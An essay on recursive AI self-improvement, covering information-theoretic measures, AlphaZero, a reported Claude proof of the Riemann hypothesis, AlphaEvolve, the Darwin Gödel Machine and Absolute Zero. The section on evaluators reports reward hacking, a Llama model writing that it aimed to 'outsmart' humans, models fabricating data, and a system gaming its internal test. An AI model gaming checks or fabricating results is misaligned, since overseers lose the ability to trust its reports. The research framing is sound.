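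An eavesdropper could crack this toy version in seconds. But if the primes have 300 digits each, multiplying them by the school method takes about 90,000 single-digit multiplications, while finding them by trial division takes around 10^297 divisions. Much faster factoring methods exist, but RSA relies on the assumption that none is practical for numbers this large.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give a similar example in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. An opponent's encrypted messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could work out the plans from them. But the messages are almost worthless to someone who can't decrypt them. A computer that spent a year factoring a public key, with no contact with the outside world, could then read every message encrypted with that key.

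### Chess from the rules alone

AlphaZero is probably the best-known AI system to gain ability in this way. In December 2017, DeepMind reported that it had learned chess from the rules and from games against itself, without any human games. After four hours of training, it was stronger than Stockfish, one of the best chess programs of the time. In a 100-game match, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Many processors ran in parallel during those four hours, and *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) refers to thousands of hours of processor time.

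DeepMind gave AlphaZero the rules (including what counts as a win), a neural network design and a learning procedure. Training produced everything else, including a repertoire of openings, estimates of what each piece is worth in different positions, tactics and long-term strategy. The trained network takes megabytes to store, but a fairly short program could regenerate it, given enough time and a fixed source of pseudorandom numbers, so it has little algorithmic information. Finzi and colleagues reasonably object that this is the wrong measure if it implies that AlphaZero learned next to nothing.

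AlphaZero received no new facts about chess during training. It needed no outside feedback to evaluate its games, because it could work out who won from the rules. Zenil and colleagues don't count self-play as a closed loop, since the rules and the win condition stay fixed while the player changes. The winner doesn't depend on what the program expected, which helps explain why AlphaZero kept improving while R-Zero, which judged its answers by majority vote, eventually got worse.

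### The Riemann hypothesis

People supplied much more in a recent case from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. A week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof around 2035, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

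According to Alpöge's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, Alpöge directed the work toward combining two quite different ideas that had appeared together in a simplified setting, and guided it to a matching situation in the real problem. Claude then made dozens of contributions that amazed him and, he writes, "far outpaced me near the finish line". The timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. Claude had also trained on a great deal of existing mathematics, so unlike AlphaZero, it did not start with only the rules.

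The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the files. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem was exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers accepted the proof. Two of those checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

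Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the result depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Given those axioms, the truth of the hypothesis carried zero bits of information even before it was proved. But finding the proof took about six weeks, even with Claude and the ideas already in the literature. One independent checker processed the whole proof in under 28 minutes, according to Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

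On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a version that proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. Even if each line had only ten characters, drawn from 100 symbols, a program that tried every string would have to go through about 10^1,520,000 of them to reach a proof of that length.

### What a proof checker adds

A proof checker adds no facts about the physical world. Its result for any string follows from the rules of logic, so a model with those rules and unlimited time could predict every result, but real models can't. Suppose a model writes 1,000 candidate proofs, exactly one of which is valid, and gives each the same chance of being the valid one. Finding the valid proof with the checker then provides about 10 bits of information that the model didn't have. Training can use this result to make the model more likely to use the methods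 that produced the valid proof.

Li and colleagues count proof checkers among the outside signals that let a training loop improve. Proof checkers do help in practice, but the formula Li and colleagues use doesn't account for this, because no signal can add information about a theorem whose truth is already certain. Explaining the benefit requires a measure of information that depends on what a system can work out with its available computing power.

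### Usable information

Xu and colleagues proposed such a measure in 2020. They start from a set *V* of prediction methods that an observer is able to use. Each method assigns probabilities to the possible values of *Y*, with or without a clue *X*. H_V(*Y*) is the lowest average improbability, in bits, that any method in *V* can give to the actual value without the clue, and H_V(*Y*|*X*) is the lowest it can give with the clue. The usable information is the difference:

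I_V(*X* → *Y*) = H_V(*Y*) − H_V(*Y*|*X*).

If *V* includes every possible method, this is ordinary mutual information.

A good test is a staircase light that is on when exactly one of its two switches is up. Suppose each switch is equally likely to be up or down, and an observer can predict whether the light is on only from a weighted sum of the switch positions.

| Clue | Mutual information with the light | Usable information |
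|---|---|---|
| The positions of the two switches | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Whether the positions differ | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Two switches determine whether a light is on, but an observer that can only use a weighted sum of their positions predicts the light no better than chance. If another program first compares the two positions and passes on the result, the same observer can predict the light perfectly.

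Xu and colleagues say that computation can create usable information, "in violation of the data processing inequality". *Data Checklist* (2024) more accurately describes processing as making existing information more usable, without violating the inequality. The inequality is a theorem about mutual information, which is a different quantity from usable information.

Xu and colleagues took videos of moving handwritten digits, each 20 frames long, and tried to recover the order of the frames from usable information, measured by how well a neural network could predict one frame from another. When the digits moved partly at random, this method recovered the order perfectly. When the motion was deterministic, every pair of frames had the same mutual information, so mutual information could not be used to order them. Usable information still gave the correct order for frames fewer than nine apart.

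In tests, methods for removing traces of a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from data worked well against the kind of neural network they had been trained against, but other networks could still recover the attribute. So how much usable information the data contain depends on the system using them.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is another example. A proof checker can use all 17 million lines, but people can't yet read them as an explanation. By 22 November, Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide in ordinary mathematical language, but thirteen of the guide's hypotheses were still unproved.

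### Epiplexity

Usable information is measured relative to a particular thing to predict. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of how much a learner with limited computing power can absorb from data before anyone knows what the data will be used for. They call it epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity.

The definition considers every program that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit *T*. For each program, add its own length to the average number of bits needed to record the data using its predictions. Let *P*\* be the program with the smallest total. Then

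S_T(*X*) = |*P*\*| and H_T(*X*) = E[log2 1/*P*\*(*X*)].

The length of the program, S_T, is called the epiplexity, and it measures the structure that the learner can find. The time-bounded entropy, H_T, measures what still looks random to the learner. For a million tosses of a fair coin, the best program just gives each side a probability of one half, so the epiplexity is tiny and the time-bounded entropy is a million bits.

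A secure pseudorandom generator can stretch a random 256-bit seed into a million bits that look random to anyone without the seed. The output's Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits, but its time-bounded entropy is close to a million. Holloway's inequality, that a deterministic function can't increase entropy, therefore doesn't hold for time-bounded entropy. This particular increase is useless, since it is all apparent noise.

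Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata to see whether simple computation could also produce structure. These are rows of cells, each on or off, that change in steps. A fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict what a random row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps.

| Rule | Progress in training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
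|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Quickly reached the best possible predictions | Low | Low |
| 30 | None | High | Low |
| 54 | Slow but continuing | Medium | High |

The three rules are equally simple and take the same amount of computing to run, but a model can learn much more from the output of some than others.

Nobody can search through every program, so these figures are estimates from neural networks. The simpler method adds up how far the model's prediction error is above its final level at each step of training. A more rigorous method usually gives values several times smaller but tends to rank datasets in a similar order, so comparisons between datasets are more trustworthy than the absolute numbers.

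The order of the data matters too. A model that reads "83, 97, 8,051" only has to multiply to predict the last number, while one that reads "8,051, 83, 97" has to factor 8,051. Shannon entropy is the same in both orders. Finzi and colleagues tested the effect on a large collection of chess games, training some models on the moves followed by the final position and others on the reverse order. Given enough computing, the models trained on the reverse order made less accurate predictions but had higher epiplexity. After further training, they were about as good as the others at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

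A model can also learn a skill that was missing from the program that generated its data. A detective novelist knows the murderer from the start, but a reader has to work it out from the clues. Finzi and colleagues generated random sequences of eight symbols from a table of the chances that one symbol would follow another. They hid part of the table from the model, which learned to estimate the missing chances from the sequence itself. The generating program had the full table, so it never estimated anything. The model gained this skill through its learning procedure and computing time.

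Epiplexity doesn't measure ability, however, and Finzi and colleagues stress that a high value doesn't guarantee success at any particular task. In another experiment with rule 54, giving models more computing power at first raised the epiplexity, as they learned more shortcuts. Past a certain point, simulating the rule step by step worked better. That takes a much shorter program, so the epiplexity suddenly fell. A self-improving system could likewise get better by replacing many complicated methods with a single simple one.

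### Facts that calculation can't supply

A sceptic can accept all of this and still object that calculation cannot settle what the existing evidence leaves open. Zenil and colleagues make this distinction, arguing that more computing reveals consequences already implicit in the data, such as the factors of a number, while new measurements change the data.

Suppose a computer has stored a complete picture of a grid of 1,048,576 cells, blank except for one marked cell. The picture contains all 20 bits of the mark's position. If the computer has time to read only 8,192 cells, it extracts only 0.17 of those bits on average, and with enough time it extracts all 20. But if someone then moves the mark on the grid at random, further work on the old picture won't show where it went.

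The objection holds for facts that could have been otherwise given everything the system knows, such as the coin-toss answer key, a stranger's height, or last night's rainfall in Toronto. Finzi and colleagues suggest that if a large enough computer could simulate the processes that produce natural data, synthetic data could in principle replace all of it. Even then, someone would have to observe the starting conditions and the laws of physics to know what to simulate.

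A system can gain ability without gaining information in mathematics, in games with known rules and in making a program faster. Many practical problems depend on both calculation and information from outside. The shape of a protein follows largely from its sequence and the laws of physics, but for decades laboratories measured shapes because calculating them was too hard. A better method of calculation can make some of these measurements unnecessary.

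AI research is also partly calculation. Whether a new training method reduces a model's errors on a fixed set of problems depends on the code, the data and the random numbers, so testing the method is a long computation whose result nobody knows in advance. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including the design of better AI. Testing a training method is slower and less exact than checking a proof, and a good score on fixed problems may not carry over to other work. But a system could make a lot of progress this way without new information about the world outside its data centre. It would still need data from patients to determine whether a new drug works on them.

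## What happens when self-improving systems get outside feedback?

Most self-improving AI systems built since 2025 work by trial and error. A language model proposes a change, such as a new version of a program, and an evaluator scores it. The evaluator is a test, checker, measurement or person that applies a standard the system does not alter. The system keeps the changes that score well and repeats the process, building on them.

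The closed-loop bound doesn't apply to a system that gets outside feedback, because the evaluator's score can carry information that the system's own state does not determine. How much the system improves depends on what the evaluator measures, how often it gives a result and how many good changes are left to find.

### AlphaEvolve

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, improves computer programs. A programmer supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs. AlphaEvolve then takes programs from its database and has a language model rewrite parts of them. It runs and scores the new versions, and adds the best of those that work to the database. It also keeps programs of different kinds, so that the search isn't limited to minor variants of one idea.

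As with the shortest-network program, the person who writes the evaluator doesn't need to know the answer. Multiplying two 4×4 tables of numbers takes 64 multiplications by the school method and 49 by Volker Strassen's 1969 method. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system found a method for complex numbers that takes 48. Anyone can check such a method by confirming that it gives the right products and counting the multiplications. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution about 75% of the time and improved on it 20%.

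AlphaEvolve has also sped up a calculation in Gemini, the Google language model it runs on, cutting Gemini's training time by 1%. A scheduling rule it discovered recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to design its next AI chips by May 2026. In two days, it also found better rules for managing a cache, a store of frequently used data. Finding such rules had previously taken people months.

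*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user normally supplies the evaluator. Deciding what the evaluator should reward can take a long time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months refining their goals for AlphaEvolve, because they discovered some of the constraints on a good solution only as they worked.

The method works without Google's software. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

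### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

Their system starts with one coding agent, which is a language model plus the tools and instructions it uses to edit and run code. At each step, an agent examines the records of its own attempts at a benchmark, chooses a feature to add and writes it into its own code. The benchmark then scores the modified agent, which goes into an archive if it can still edit code. The system favours agents with high scores and few descendants when it picks the next one to modify, but every agent in the archive has some chance of being picked. This matters because a change that lowers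 the score can still lead to better agents later. Twice in one run, an agent scored lower than its parent but had a descendant that outscored every earlier agent.

After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the original. Many of the improvements were practical, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it, or making several attempts at a task and picking the best. The improvements also worked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model the system had not used during the run. With that model, the original agent solved 19% of the tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

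A second run used Polyglot, a benchmark with problems in several programming languages. The best agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks used in the run but 30.7% on the full benchmark, where the original agent scored 14.2%. Some drop is normal when researchers pick the best of many noisy scores, because the highest score is usually due partly to luck.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed. In one version, the original agent made all the modifications, so improvements in coding didn't lead to better modifications, and progress soon tapered off. In another, which had no archive, one bad change made later progress harder. Self-modification therefore helped, but none of these runs removed the benchmark.

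The language model never changed, and the system could not alter the rules for choosing agents. Later systems relax some of these restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by its whole line of descendants. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Hyperagents also makes the procedure for modifying agents editable.

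A 2026 system called A-Evolve-Training goes further by training the model. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, calls it the closest published system to an AI that develops AI models from end to end. The system ran the later stages of training for a model with 30 billion parameters (adjustable settings), working for several weeks without human involvement. It proposed changes to the data and methods, launched training runs and decided what to keep. The resulting model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard and placed eighth out of about 4,000. The best human entry scored 0.87. People had still set the goal and the range of changes the system could try.

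### Absolute Zero and R-Zero

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on problems the models wrote themselves. A model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The model then has to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or write a program that fits several examples. Python checks the answer. The model gets no reward for writing problems that it always or never solves, and otherwise gets more reward for harder ones.

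A 7-billion-parameter model raised its average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although all its training problems were about code. The average score rose by 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and by 13.2 points for a 14-billion-parameter model. On tests similar to the training problems, the smallest model levelled off after about 200 training steps, while the larger two kept improving.

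Python gives results faster and more reliably than the model could work them out, though like a proof checker, it supplies no facts about the physical world.

R-Zero, by contrast, has no evaluator in the sense used here, because it marks answers by the model's own majority vote, which changes as the model does. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reported that a model with 4 billion parameters improved from 42.58 to 49.07 on mathematics tests over three rounds, then fell to 46.52 in the fourth. As a check, the majority votes were compared with answers from GPT-4o, a stronger model, and agreed on 79% of the problems from the first round but only 63% of those from the third. The problems had become harder, so the model's own answers were less reliable. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round.

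In the short run, R-Zero did better than Absolute Zero on mathematics, finishing 3.5 points ahead when Huang and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with both methods. Most of R-Zero's early votes were right, and it practised on mathematics while Absolute Zero practised on code. An outside evaluator therefore doesn't guarantee faster progress at first, but it doesn't become less accurate as the problems get harder.

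*Dr. Zero* (2026) applies a similar method to agents that answer questions by searching for information. These agents can find facts the model never had, which neither R-Zero nor Absolute Zero can do. They trained without any human-written questions and answers, and matched or beat agents trained with them.

| System | What scores the changes | Result | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | A program written for each problem | Improved the best known solution to 20% of more than 50 open problems | The problem, a starting program and usually the evaluator |
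| Darwin Gödel Machine | Coding benchmarks | 20% to 50% on SWE-bench | The language model, the benchmark and the rules for choosing agents |
| Absolute Zero | Python | 40.2 to 50.4 on coding and mathematics | The starting model, three types of problem and Python |
| R-Zero | The model's own majority vote | 42.58 to 49.07 on mathematics, then 46.52 | The starting model and the training procedure |

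### Weakening or removing the evaluator

The main experiments on the Darwin Gödel Machine and Absolute Zero did not test what happens without the evaluator. R-Zero provides a partial test. It normally trains only on problems where between three and seven of the model's ten answers agree. This filter removes problems that are too easy, as well as many that are ambiguous or make no sense, since answers to those tend to be scattered. Without it, R-Zero's average score fell by 1.7 points on mathematics and 4.5 points on general reasoning.

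Chen and colleagues describe a more direct test, the Mirror Loop study. Models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds with no outside check. New information in each revision fell by 55% over the ten rounds, as the models increasingly reworded what they had already written. Adding one outside check in the third round got them making progress again.

An accurate evaluator doesn't guarantee steady improvement. The survey also reports work by Lin, who trained models to write code and rewarded them only when the code passed real tests. Performance rose and then collapsed during the same run, sometimes almost to zero. The reward was correct, so something in the training process must have caused the collapse.

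Across the papers they surveyed, Chen and colleagues found that systems improve more when their feedback is more reliable. They rank proof checkers as the most reliable, followed by running code, trained judges (including language models that grade other models' work), and finally a model's confidence in its own answers. They describe this as a pattern they noticed, not a measured law. It may partly reflect subject matter, because proof checkers and running code are used in mathematics and programming, where models have also had the most training.

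### How much AI research AI does

Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on the share of their research that AI does. In a September 2026 post about the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

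OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, without help, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

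These figures measure different things, so they can't be combined into one number for how much faster research is going. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

People still choose most of what to work on. Chen and colleagues cite an Anthropic essay that reports rapid progress in carrying out research but describes choosing a direction as the remaining bottleneck. In their view, part of this choice is judging whether a proposed project is sound, which researchers can test. In one test, twelve leading models assessed 1,099 research proposals and were consistently too optimistic. The other part is deciding which questions to ask and when to abandon one, and Chen and colleagues know of no reliable way to measure this.

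In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. This gap is what one would expect if progress depends on good evaluators. It could narrow if people find better ways to check open-ended work, or if skills learned on checkable problems carry over, as Absolute Zero's did from code to mathematics.

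### A few bits per trial

As with the 100 switches, a pass-or-fail result provides at most one bit, and far less when failure is almost certain. If the chance of passing is 1 in 10, each trial gives 0.47 bits on average. At 1 in 1,000, each gives 0.011 bits, so getting one bit takes about 88 trials. At 1 in a million, it takes about 47,000.

The Darwin Gödel Machine shows how little information outside feedback can provide. If all 80 new agents had attempted the standard 60 tasks on SWE-bench, the benchmark would have produced 4,800 results over the two-week run. That is at most 4,800 bits, enough for about 600 letters of text. The agents learned more from the detailed records of their attempts, and a few took a longer test, but the total was still small for such a large improvement.

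It was enough because the language model already contained a great deal of knowledge about programming. The benchmark only had to show which of the model's proposals worked, and picking the best of 80 agents takes 6.3 bits. A system that starts with worse proposals needs far more trials. So the number of bits in the feedback doesn't by itself limit how much a system's ability can grow, but a system that relies on rare successes will learn slowly.

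Researchers can get more information from each trial. They can measure how fast a program runs, which shows how close it is to a target, instead of checking only whether it beats the target. They can also give more specific feedback. Chen and colleagues describe a system called FLARE, in which a small model identifies the lines of a failed program most likely to contain the mistake.

Choosing problems of the right difficulty also helps. An outside grader's marks are most informative when about half the answers are right, which is roughly the difficulty R-Zero aims for. R-Zero has no outside grader, so it can find problems of that difficulty but can't always get good answers to them.

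### Evaluators that are wrong or gamed

Even if an evaluator has a low error rate, most of the changes it approves can be useless. Suppose 1 in 100 proposed changes is a real improvement, and a test accepts all of these but also 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 proposals, it accepts 100 real improvements and 495 other changes, so only 17% of the accepted changes are real improvements. The same test becomes less useful as good ideas run out. If real improvements become ten times rarer, the figure drops to 2%.

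Running a second, independent test on the changes that passed would raise the 17% to 80%, but only if the two tests make different mistakes. A program that exploits a flaw they share will pass both.

Systems that optimise hard against a test are likely to find such flaws. The survey cites research by Gao and colleagues on reward models, which are trained to predict what people will approve of. As a system scores higher on a reward model, the true quality of its work rises at first and then falls. A judge that shares the system's weights has a further problem. Tan and colleagues found that rewards based on a model's confidence favour its confident mistakes, making them harder to correct.

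Tests can also leave bad behaviour uncorrected if they don't measure it. Absolute Zero uses Python to check whether a model's answers are right, but not the reasoning that led to them. When Zhao and colleagues trained a Llama model this way, it once wrote that its aim was to "outsmart" both machines and "less intelligent humans". One passage doesn't show that the model had such a goal, but nothing in the reward discouraged the model from writing it.

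AI-written research is especially hard to evaluate. In a study called ResearchArena, an automated reviewer that saw only the manuscripts rated the best agent's papers as highly as the average human submission to a major AI conference. The papers looked worse once reviewers also examined the code and data behind them. Another study gave seven leading models tasks they couldn't complete honestly because data was missing. All seven made up data, though some disclosed it.

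One response is to let the evaluator improve along with the system, as the Red Queen Gödel Machine does by evolving agents and their evaluators together. This may keep the test from becoming too easy, but if the system can change its own standard, that standard may drift, as R-Zero's does. The system still needs an outside check at some point to show whether the new standard is better than the old one.

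During the A-Evolve-Training run, candidates reached record scores on the system's internal test without doing any better on the external target. The system detected this mismatch and began to treat a suspiciously high internal score as evidence against a candidate. Chen and colleagues take this as the first sign outside a controlled experiment that a system can recover from a corrupted measure. The system could recover because it had an external measure to compare with the internal one.

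### Slow experiments and bottlenecks

Checking a short program takes a fraction of a second, but many experiments in AI research take much longer. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks and was expensive, even though it never trained a model. Testing an idea that works only in very large models may require training one. A faster AI researcher can plan such an experiment sooner and waste fewer attempts, but still has to wait for it to finish.

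In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that bottlenecks like this one will slow self-improvement. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth doesn't change, the whole process is only ten times faster.

For example, AlphaEvolve sped up one calculation in Gemini's training by 23%, which reduced total training time by 1%, so that calculation must have taken only about 5% of the total. Even making it infinitely fast would save no more than that, so the next improvement has to come from elsewhere.

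It remains uncertain how much a shortage of computing power would slow AI progress. Chen and colleagues report a study by Whitfill and Wu that used data from four leading AI companies to estimate whether extra research labour can make up for such a shortage. It can in one version of their model, so better software alone could speed up progress, but not in the version that accounts for the growing size of the largest training runs. More data could show which version is right.

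### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. People catch the easy fish first, and each later catch takes longer. In the United States, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would have the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem rather than the people working on it.

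This is probably true of AI research too, but it doesn't show that progress will slow down, because better AI systems would also be better at finding the remaining ideas. Suppose AI does all the research, its ability first doubles after 12 months, and each doubling also doubles its research speed. The pace of later doublings then depends on how much harder each one is than the one before.

| Difficulty of each doubling, compared with the previous one | Months taken by the first four doublings | Doublings completed in ten years |
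|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 | No limit on paper |
| 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 |
| 3 times | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 | 4 |

Ideas get harder to find in every row. In the top row, the AI's research speed grows faster than the difficulty, and the total time never exceeds 48 months, however many doublings there are. In reality, something else would stop this first, such as a shortage of electricity or chips. In the bottom row, the AI never stops improving, but after four doublings the next one takes five years.

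One of Thorstad's own examples fits the top row surprisingly well. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, but by the end each doubling took 18 times as much research as at the start. Over about 21 doublings, that means each one took only about 15% more research than the last. If doubling the transistors had also doubled the researchers' ability, progress would have accelerated.

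It didn't, and Thorstad argues that this is because intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, weather prediction and other areas, exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in performance. This objection is important because it would mean that research speed in the table less than doubles each time.

But whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale. Every extra 400 points in a chess rating multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. The argument depends on how much better a system has become at AI research, which neither scale measures.

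Thorstad accepts that these arguments don't make an intelligence explosion physically impossible, but he thinks they put the burden of proof on people who predict one, because sustained accelerating growth is rare and many such trends have flattened out. That is a reasonable starting point for someone with no other evidence, but it should carry less weight as companies measure what AI contributes to their research. The current figures aren't enough to decide the matter because they cover how much of the work AI does and which tasks it completes, while the table depends on how much research each further improvement takes and how much that improvement speeds up the next. A company could estimate both by recording the researchers, AI agents and computing power used to develop each new model, then comparing several generations.
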